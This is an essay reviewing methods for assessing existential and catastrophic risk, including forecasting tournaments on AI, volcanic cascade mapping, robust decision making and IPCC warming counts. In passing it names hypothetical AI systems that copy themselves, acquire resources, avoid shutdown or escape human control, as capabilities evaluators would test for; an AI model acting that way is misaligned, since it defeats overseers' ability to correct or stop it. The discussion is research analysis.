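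In *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply to Baum, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept the trade-off but say the field could easily improve on both counts. Both claims can be true if most researchers fall well short of what their chosen method allows. Someone who offers a personal opinion can list her reasons in an afternoon, and Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of training teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably. These steps would improve the opinion, though they would not make it equivalent to a climate model.

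His third point is the most useful for judging the shared toolkit. He thinks quantifying a risk matters only when the number could change a decision. If a measure reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, people should take it whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers often ignore the numbers and are more interested in the analysis behind them.

### The persuasion tournament

Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran something close to the structured exercise that Beard and colleagues had asked for. Tetlock had helped to discover "superforecasters", people who consistently predicted world events better than others, including professional intelligence analysts. Their advantage shrank considerably on questions more than a year ahead. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede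 that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, first with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts and then in mixed groups. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to reward accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be scored in time to pay participants, the organisers also rewarded them for predicting what the others would forecast.

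The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while the median domain expert put it at 6%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 9% for superforecasters and 20% for experts. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI, where the median estimates of extinction risk were 0.38% for superforecasters and about 3% for experts.

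Estimates differed even on the order of the risks, which people who defend rough numbers often say is all they need to get right. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, so they considered nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause it. In *The Precipice*, Ord had put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times the risk from nuclear war. His figures are for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, but that probably can't explain such a large reversal.

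Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the full report on the tournament, describes large disagreements and minimal convergence. Closing the gap looks possible, since by Bayes's rule someone who starts at 1% would reach 6% after seeing evidence about six times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. But in four months of argument, with money offered for persuading people, apparently the superforecasters saw nothing they considered that strong, and the experts saw nothing they considered equally strong in the other direction.

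Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed version, remark that this would be puzzling if the participants had patiently weighed the evidence as Bayesians. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views once the result is unlikely to embarrass them.

### Why argument changed so little

Participants who commented on the forum gave more mundane explanations. One remembered that a single early forecast took about 90 minutes, and that replies often arrived more than a week later, when he had forgotten the subject. His team had a dozen members, most with anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comments could ever work for something so complicated and had wanted to set up calls. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

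A smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), dealt with many of these problems. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After about two months of reading and discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither side had moved much. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence that was about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't.

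The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many of the sceptics evidently believed that AI could go very badly but thought it would take longer.

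Other results from the tournament suggest that forecasters' general outlook drives their long-range estimates. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too, although these risks involve different facts. Those most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that personality mattered, since experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably more open than most to unusual ideas.

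The estimates may still reflect more than temperament, since someone who thinks modern societies are fragile has good reason to worry more about every hazard. The commenter also described the dispute over AI as mostly between an "inside view", which reasons from how the technology works, and an "outside view", which asks how often dramatic predictions have come true. If these different judgements about what counts as evidence explain most of the gap, adding more forecasters from either side won't help much, because people who share an outlook make correlated errors.

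The wording of the question can matter more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", estimated the risk of extinction at about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. The odds version also showed examples of very unlikely events, which could account for some of the difference. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a commenter pointed out that the effect could be much smaller than six orders of magnitude and still matter.

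### Scoring the short questions

The tournament asked 172 questions so that people could check at least some of the answers within a few years. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

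| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the last of these, scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But the four mistakes aren't independent, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have made all of them.

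Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

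The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate overall, and that both easily beat a sample of the educated public. The typical member of the public scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by roughly one standard deviation.

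However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group median did slightly better than the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the scores to choose advisers on extinction, because a rule that always predicts humanity will survive the year has been right every year so far.

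The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. This leaves open whether skill carries over to long-term forecasts, because 38 questions, many of them related, measure individual skill poorly, and the groups' average scores were so similar that there was little variation to explain. It does mean that neither side can claim to have the better forecasters. The experts foresaw more of the progress in AI, but AI that wins mathematics competitions sooner than expected may or may not be more likely to kill people.

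Another set of questions resolves in 2030. In one, participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The expert panel up to 2026

In 2025 the institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. A government that relied on one expert's range of outcomes would therefore miss much of the uncertainty. The panel's forecasts mostly fell far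 short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

The panellists seem to have been too cautious about AI progress. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, they forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The forecast was still much too low, but AI systems improved less than the scores suggest.

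The research group METR measures the longest software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey held in April and May 2026. When the survey opened, the length for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

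These forecasters do seem to learn. Nine months earlier, the panel had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts in the 2022 tournament, but the median superforecaster now expects systems to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. Arguments changed almost nobody's forecasts in 2022, whereas a few years of AI results have coincided with some changes. This comparison is only suggestive because it draws on different studies with partly different participants.

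The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expects it by 2050. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The same experts underestimated progress on two benchmarks, which is a reason to think 2050 is more likely too late than too early. Those errors don't show by how much, because a benchmark measures a narrow skill, and someone can be wrong about programming tests but right that lawyers' and managers' work will take longer.

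One way to settle a question that has no agreed test is to ask forecasters to predict other people's future opinions, but the people who run the survey can misread the answers. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would choose each as the best description. *Introducing LEAP* first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. But someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for rapid progress while thinking it had no chance of happening. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report. They could do this because the question and the answers were public and precise.

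The errors about AI came to light for the same reason, which is an advantage of numerical forecasts over vaguer methods. This advantage is mostly limited to questions whose outcomes are already known, and estimates for 2100 have not been corrected in this way.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case against relying on these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They write that a probability can be based on past cases, as when insurers count car accidents, on theory, as when astronomers use physics and the sizes of known objects to calculate the risk of extinction by asteroid, or on subjective judgement. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so only subjective judgement is left, and they think putting a number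 on it makes it seem more authoritative than it is. They add that a government needs reasons that people who don't share a forecaster's outlook could accept, particularly before it imposes a burdensome restriction such as a ban on releasing AI models openly.

They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill with very small probabilities, and the arithmetic of scoring supports this doubt. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 events whose true chance is one in a million. She has overstated each chance ten-thousandfold, but her expected Brier penalties add up to only 0.01. Saying 60% on a single ordinary question where the true chance is 70% would add as much to her expected penalty. Under a logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, just two of the overestimates would add about as much as that one ordinary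 error. Tournaments could therefore test this skill better than they usually do, but only on rare events that happen often enough to be counted.

One reply is that forecasters can break a question into parts that are easier to estimate. A forecaster quoted in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* grants that nuclear war is almost a textbook case of uncertainty without past statistics, but thinks this brings it closer to ordinary risk. The method works for parts with a record, such as how often false alarms occur, but the flu dispute shows how badly it can work when the parts are guesses too.

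A better reply starts from Baum's point about decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule would halve the chance of extinction by AI but delay medical advances that would have saved 100,000 people. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the rule saves more lives than the delay loses if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 40,000. The tournament's superforecasters and experts would both support the rule, although their estimates differ eightfold, so their disagreement doesn't matter for this decision. If the delay would instead lose 30 million lives, the threshold rises to 0.75%. The experts, at 3%, would still support the rule, but the superforecasters, at 0.38%, would oppose it. The government would then have to choose between two outlooks that four months of argument couldn't reconcile.

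Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in the second case, but it may have some force in the first. A commenter on the tournament wondered whether experts answering in odds would have said 1 in 50,000, which is just below the break-even point for the cheaper rule. Until someone repeats the experiment with experts, we can't rule out that even a margin that looks comfortable is partly due to the answer format.

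Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are worthwhile over a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Baum would presumably agree, and so would many people who worry about AI. But someone who rejects every costly measure until the probabilities are reliable is also judging that the risk is probably too small to justify the cost, and ought to defend that judgement too. The demand for reasons that everybody could accept is similarly hard to meet for inaction, since people with different outlooks also disagree about the harm from doing nothing.

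Advisers can give a minister a range of estimates and say how much confidence they deserve, rather than giving one number or none. Beard and colleagues commend the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports use one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how much confidence the evidence and expert agreement justify. An adviser following this approach could report that informed people's estimates of the chance of extinction by AI this century range from about one in a thousand to one in five, with very low confidence in any figure.

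## What other methods of risk analysis add and cost

A minister who hears that the chance of extinction from AI is between one in a thousand and one in five still has to decide what to fund. Some researchers think she should start with other questions, such as what her country depends on or which policies would work tolerably well however the future turns out. Their methods come mostly from disaster studies and long-term planning, where people often have to act without reliable probabilities.

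### Starting from weaknesses

A threat model starts with something that could kill a great many people. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, start with the society that it would hit. Their paper, which first appeared in 2018, multiplies the three parts into which disaster researchers split a risk:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

To use the framework, a researcher picks something that people depend on, lists the ways it could fail, and sorts each weakness by how it came about:

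- Ontological weaknesses come with being human, such as needing food and air.
- Passive weaknesses exist because nobody has put a defence in place, such as a system for deflecting asteroids.
- Active weaknesses are side effects of what people have built, such as centralised electricity grids that a solar flare could knock out.
- Intentional weaknesses are ones that somebody keeps on purpose, such as nuclear missiles that are ready to launch on a warning that may be false.

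She sorts exposures in much the same way and ends up with a list of weaknesses and possible remedies. The cause of a weakness affects the remedy. A government can pay for a missing asteroid defence, but generals keep missiles on alert because they think this deters an attack. Liu and colleagues quote the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who argued that nuclear weapons would deter nobody if they could never go off. An engineer who treated the launch system as a design fault would therefore misunderstand the problem.

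The multiplication is mainly a reminder that halving a vulnerability reduces risk as much as halving the hazard does. It is hard to use for calculation because vulnerability has no unit, so nobody can say whether spending a billion dollars on more varied crops would halve it or reduce it by 1%. The categories also overlap. Liu and colleagues suggest that the internet might count as an exposure, list electricity grids as vulnerabilities and put AI under both headings. Two careful researchers could sort the same facts differently, and the framework provides no way to tell which of them is wrong.

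Liu and colleagues concede that the extra complexity makes it harder to decide on a response, and they leave open whether the benefits justify this. They also warn that trying to remove one weakness can create another. They defend their approach by arguing that the narrower one can give governments false confidence. Preventing nuclear war and defeating a pandemic would be historic successes, but humanity could still succumb to social strife or the collapse of ecosystems a few decades later. They add that better governance would be useful anyway. This makes many of their remedies easy to support, but a government that can't afford all of them still has to choose among them.

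### What different disasters have in common

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, start with known disasters. They break each one into the critical systems it would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. For example, if nobody managed to deflect a large asteroid, it might raise dust that spread through the atmosphere and damaged the food supply. Experts from different fields fill in the parts they know about, and the resulting table shows where disasters overlap.

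Their table of eight scenarios lists asteroid impacts, volcanic supereruptions and nuclear war as events that could block enough sunlight to cause mass starvation. A way to produce food without sunlight would help after any of them, but researchers who study one hazard at a time can easily undervalue it. For example, if it cost $100 million and were worth $50 million against each hazard (these numbers are invented), three specialists working separately would all reject it, although its benefits would add up to $150 million.

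That sum uses expected value, so the classification seems to complement the shared toolkit more than compete with it. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that relevance to several risks doesn't make a measure a priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probabilities also matter.

Avin and colleagues also hope that unexplored parts of the classification will lead researchers to risks nobody has thought of. The scheme has seven groups of critical systems, three groups of spread mechanisms and four levels at which prevention can fail. Since a scenario can involve one or more of each, even these broad groups allow 13,335 combinations. A research centre could spend decades working through them, and Avin and colleagues admit that even an exhaustive search wouldn't rule out surprises.

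The table leaves out failures of prevention because including them would have required much finer distinctions between scenarios. This makes it less useful to a health minister, since a pandemic that starts with a laboratory leak and one that starts on a poorly monitored farm occupy the same place in the table but call for different policies.

The original 2018 version of the paper named a handful of areas that deserved more attention, including how people would function if a pandemic restricted human contact. Two years later, governments had to work that out in a hurry. The list was short, so its authors deserve some credit for foresight, but it's hard to say how much because they gave no probability or date.

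### A moderate eruption, analysed twice

Volcanologists measure explosive eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), where each step up means an eruption about ten times as large. People looking for hazards that could cause extinction concentrate on supereruptions, at VEI 8. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), written for the US government at the American research organisation RAND, takes this approach. *Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2024) examines eruptions between VEI 3 and VEI 6, which are far too small to starve humanity by cooling the planet.

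Their method is a form of cascade mapping. They compared the locations of active volcanoes with those of shipping lanes, submarine cables, air routes and factories to find places where these cluster and traffic can't easily be rerouted. They also drew an event tree, which starts with an eruption and branches into direct effects such as ash and mudflows, then the systems these would disrupt, then the consequences elsewhere. They found at least seven "pinch points", including northern Taiwan, the Strait of Malacca and the Mediterranean.

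The Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, is another. At least 17 submarine cables run through it, and there are several volcanoes nearby. In 2006 an earthquake set off underwater landslides there that cut nine cables. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communications capacity, and eleven ships took 49 days to repair the cables. An eruption could cause similar landslides.

A government would learn quite different things from the two analyses:

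| | Supereruption | Moderate eruption at a pinch point |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | About once in 15,000 years | No estimate for any of the seven places |
| Main route to harm | Sulphur gases cool the planet for up to three years and harvests suffer | Ash, landslides or tsunamis interrupt trade and communications |
| Possible measures | Monitor volcanoes, plan evacuations and prepare replacement resources | Make cables, ports and air routes less fragile, or rely less on those near volcanoes |
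| What the analysis leaves out | Smaller eruptions and most indirect effects | The chance of an eruption, and the chance that the damage would keep spreading |

The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland shows why Mani and colleagues are worried. It closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was 100 times as large but cost only about $740 million in 2021 prices, so the size of an eruption is a poor guide to its economic cost. Nor does economic cost reliably show how bad a disaster is, since Pinatubo killed hundreds of people and Eyjafjallajökull hardly anyone.

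The evidence that such an eruption could become a global catastrophe is much weaker. The largest loss that Mani and colleagues cite comes from a model in which a VEI 6 eruption at Mount Rainier, near Seattle, reduces world output by up to $7.63 trillion over five years. World output is very roughly $100 trillion a year, so this is about 1.5% of the five-year total. That would be a serious recession, but far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

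Their precedents also ended fairly quickly. Planes were flying over Europe again within days, and the 2021 Suez Canal blockage lasted six days. People repaired things, rerouted traffic or waited. A cascade map tends to miss this because its arrows show that one failure could cause another, but not how often it would or what people would do to stop it. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, set out to make the missing connection between research on systemic causes and research on worst-case outcomes.

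In an announcement by CSER, the Cambridge centre, Mani called lower-magnitude eruptions that disrupt critical systems "the more probable scenarios". Whether she is right depends on what share of these eruptions would lead to a global catastrophe, which nobody knows. Suppose that one in ten supereruptions would kill a tenth of humanity, and that a moderate eruption hits a pinch point once every 50 years. Given how rare supereruptions are, moderate eruptions would be the likelier cause of such a catastrophe only if more than about one in 3,000 of those moderate eruptions led to it. Neither cascade mapping nor a better model of supereruptions can show whether the true share is above that threshold.

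A government could still reasonably act on the map, since another $5 billion loss would be worth avoiding even if it did not affect the risk of extinction. Mani and colleagues also point out that people can make their infrastructure less fragile but can do little to prevent a supereruption.

Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities, so a preoccupation with probabilities doesn't explain why their study neglected moderate eruptions. They knew about Eyjafjallajökull and mention that it stopped flights. But Congress had asked about supervolcanoes, and they limited themselves mainly to direct effects, so the effects on trade that worry Mani fell outside the study whatever their probability.

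### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Planners call uncertainty "deep" when analysts don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is a way to choose a policy under deep uncertainty. Analysts gather the plans being considered, the factors nobody can predict, the outcomes people care about, and one or more computer models connecting them. They run each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. Then they revise the plan and run it again. They hope to find a plan that does tolerably well in most of the futures and to describe the ones in which it still fails.

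One way to measure "tolerably well" is regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future would have. Here is a very small example, with invented costs in billions of dollars that include the price of the plan itself:

| Plan | No eruption | Moderate eruption | Supereruption | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 |
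| Spare cables and ports | 5 | 30 | 990 | 390 |
| Emergency food | 20 | 90 | 600 | 60 |

A government that wanted to minimise its largest regret would choose emergency food. But if its analysts had excluded the supereruption as too far-fetched, it would choose spare cables and ports, with a largest regret of only 5. Someone therefore has to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, and that judgement is an unstated probability estimate.

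Expected value gives a different answer from the full table. At the rate in the RAND assessment, a supereruption has about a 0.7% chance of happening in a century. If a moderate eruption has a 10% chance, the expected cost is about $14 billion with spare cables and ports, $17 billion with no plan and $31 billion with emergency food. Emergency food has a lower expected cost than spare cables and ports only if the chance of a supereruption is above about 5%.

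A user of robust decision making would probably say that this 5% is the useful result, because people who can't agree whether the chance is 0.1% or 1% can still agree that it is below 5%. They might add that real analyses include far more futures and needn't rely on one extreme case. This is a good answer for problems like water supply, to which RAND researchers have applied the method, because hydrologists have decent models of rivers. Nobody has a comparable model of how a civilisation recovers from collapse, and running a bad model thousands of times doesn't correct an error that affects every run.

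### Storylines in a government assessment

Lempert was also an author of the RAND assessment, which covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. In it, Willis and colleagues give probabilities where they think the evidence is good enough. For example, they estimate that an asteroid or comet about three kilometres across hits the Earth about every ten million years. But published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. Willis and colleagues also thought that comparing such different processes mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

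They relied instead on storylines, which describe how an event would unfold without estimating how likely it is. For each hazard, they reviewed the research, traced the causes and consequences, noted how good the evidence was, and looked for points where people could intervene. In their example of a severe solar storm, people could protect electrical equipment or switch it off when a warning came, keep spare high-voltage transformers, build small local grids, or stockpile food. A planner can use this list without knowing how often such storms happen, but would need a rough estimate before deciding how many transformers to buy.

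Willis and colleagues considered unstable ecosystems, unstable societies and the loss of human capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, as well as deaths. This lets them account for a disaster that kills relatively few people but leaves no functioning government, which a count of deaths would miss.

Storylines tend to convince people too easily, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. A story with five steps, each with an even chance of following from the last, has only a 3% chance of reaching its end. Willis and colleagues count it as an advantage that storylines fit the way people perceive risk, but they partly guard against overconfidence in a story by stating how confident they are in each step. They have low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilisation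 or to extinction, which are the steps that existential risk researchers most want to understand.

The assessment had a better chance than most of changing what a government does. The law that required it, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, also requires federal officials to add a civilian protection strategy to their emergency plans and test it in an exercise. However, Congress ordered the strategy before the assessment existed, so a finished strategy wouldn't show that the findings had made a difference. The summary's five recommendations include more research, planning and international dialogue, but don't rank the six hazards.

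The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* treats the Act as a blueprint, but maintains that no government is yet making a systematic effort to understand global catastrophic risk. Official United Nations reports now also use the language of vulnerability. *What could go wrong?*, a blog post on lists of possible crises, describes a 2023 report by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction on hazards that could trigger global catastrophes when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures. Officials have evidently found these ideas useful enough to commission and publish work on them, but neither example identifies a decision that anyone would have made differently without them.

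### Sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a distinction like the one between the two kinds of eruption. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system suddenly kills everyone or permanently limits humanity's future. In an accumulative one, smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

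Someone worried about a decisive catastrophe can build a threat model by working out which abilities a system would need to escape human control, then testing for them. A government could use the results to decide which systems to keep off the market. But every system might pass these tests while automated cyberattacks and propaganda made countries less and less able to cooperate, one of the slower dangers that Liu and colleagues describe. They also point out that a single use of AI can affect several risks at once. Better surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a dictatorship find its opponents, or make nuclear deterrence less stable by revealing where countries hide their weapons.

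Someone studying accumulation would track these harms and how they affect one another. Many of them are already visible, so she could recommend measures with ordinary benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks. But she can't easily say where the critical threshold lies. Unless she specifies one, almost any social problem could count as a route to extinction, and humanity's continued survival would never count as evidence against her claims.

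Kasirzadeh contrasts this view with that of Ord, who thinks of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". The two views may be closer than they seem, because a slow decline could still include a moment after which recovery was impossible, even if nobody noticed it at the time. The gradual harm Kasirzadeh describes would then have caused an outcome that fits Ord's phrase.

Willis and colleagues expect AI to make risks such as nuclear war and pandemics worse, and they also mention that people could lose power to AI systems. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of either danger. They wrote "not applicable" under measures for recovering from an AI catastrophe, because the possible pathways were so uncertain. A vulnerability analysis would have added something here, because a country can prepare to restore its electricity and communications without knowing whether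 an AI system, a solar storm or a war will cut them off.

### Comparing and checking the results

A government that commissioned several of these analyses would struggle to combine them. The World Academy of Art and Science lists risk reports for 2026 that use different methods and reach very different conclusions. Eurasia Group, a political consultancy, starts its report with a political revolution in the United States, while the Global Challenges Foundation starts with climate change and the collapse of biodiversity. Both could be right, since one report covers the dangers of a single year and the other covers catastrophes. But an official would have no common scale for deciding which danger should get additional money.

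Numbers don't guarantee agreement either, since the forecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely after months of argument. But readers could at least see from the numbers how far apart the forecasters were. Some of the short-term forecasts have also since been checked and found wrong, while hardly anyone scores storylines or cascade maps against what happens.

Researchers could score parts of these analyses. Someone who maps the cables in the Luzon Strait could predict how much capacity Hong Kong would lose if half of them failed, and how long repairs would take. Cables fail and ports close often enough to test such predictions, though researchers would learn little from the results about a collapse from which nobody recovered. Before the exercise that the 2022 Act requires, officials could also write down which services they expect to fail and for how long, then compare this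 with what happens. They might discover that two agencies were counting on the same generators, though they wouldn't learn whether a real grid would survive.

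## What other sciences show about common methods

Older sciences have decades of publications, and many have checkable answers. This makes it easier to see in those fields whether a common toolkit changes the questions researchers ask or makes their answers worse. Applying each case to existential risk research requires care, because the field often lacks the feature that makes the case testable.

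### Which degrees of warming get studied

In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) counted how often each temperature in degrees Celsius appears in recent reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. They compared these counts with how likely each amount of warming would be if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, a level that many standard scenarios exceed by 2100.

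| Warming | Probability at 700 parts per million | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C or more | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6 °C or more | 10% | Under 1% |

More than half of the mentions were of 1.5 °C. Luke Kemp, one of the authors, also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*. A year later, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) extended the count back to the first assessment. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2 °C about equally often, but only 14% of mentions in the sixth were above 2 °C.

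The authors admit that counting mentions is a crude method. When they checked samples by hand, 70–90% of the mentions up to 4 °C referred to global warming, but only 10–40% of those above 4 °C did. For example, one mention of 8 °C was about the temperature that suits salmon.

A commenter in the forum thread under *Betting on the best case* raised the more damaging objection. Most studies of climate impacts use a high-emissions scenario called RCP8.5, which implies more than 4 °C of warming by 2100. A paper can examine that scenario in detail but refer to it only as "RCP8.5", so a search for temperatures in degrees will miss it. The commenter posted charts from an IPCC report on sea level, crops, floods and fire to show how common this was. Others pointed out that the probabilities came from a 2015 estimate that was now too high, and that reports written after the Paris Agreement naturally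 mention its 1.5 and 2 °C targets often.

The authors conceded that the gap had shrunk but maintained that it existed. They also counted mentions of RCP8.5, the hottest scenario, which rose by about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments. That seems to support the commenter more than the authors. If scientists kept studying this scenario while mentions of 1.5 °C multiplied, much of the change may be in how the reports discuss targets. The claim that research "severely" neglects warming above 3 °C looks too strong, although the commenter agreed that it would have been true if it had been about warming above 5 °C.

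Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims, following the science from the IPCC's reports into its summaries and the press. At both steps, claims shifted towards the more severe end of the range in the source. An account could therefore mention high warming too rarely and still lean towards bad outcomes.

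Even if Jehn and colleagues are right, the most likely cause is a political target rather than a shared method. They say that researchers may be meeting policymakers' demands. Emissions scenarios are a better example of a shared tool. An international committee agreed on a handful of them, and climate modellers around the world run these same scenarios so that they can compare their results. The IPCC clarified in May 2026 that it does not run models or own these scenarios.

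The committee published a new set that spring. According to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026), the hottest scenario now leads to 3.3 °C of warming by 2100 instead of 4.6 °C, because the old one assumed that coal use would grow and renewable energy would be expensive, and neither happened. Harvey's *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (2026) reports that the committee also dropped the old best case. But IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of modellers, warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C, since nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond to a given amount of emissions.

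If researchers who study crops or floods keep using the central estimate of the top scenario, they will now study a world at 3.3 °C, and research on a 4 °C world may dwindle even though no one has ruled it out. The old set of scenarios probably erred the other way. The commenter complained that many papers made the future look too bleak by combining the highest emissions with very slow growth in poor countries, which is an inconsistent pairing. When researchers all use a common set of scenarios, the committee's errors shift the whole field's attention in the same direction.

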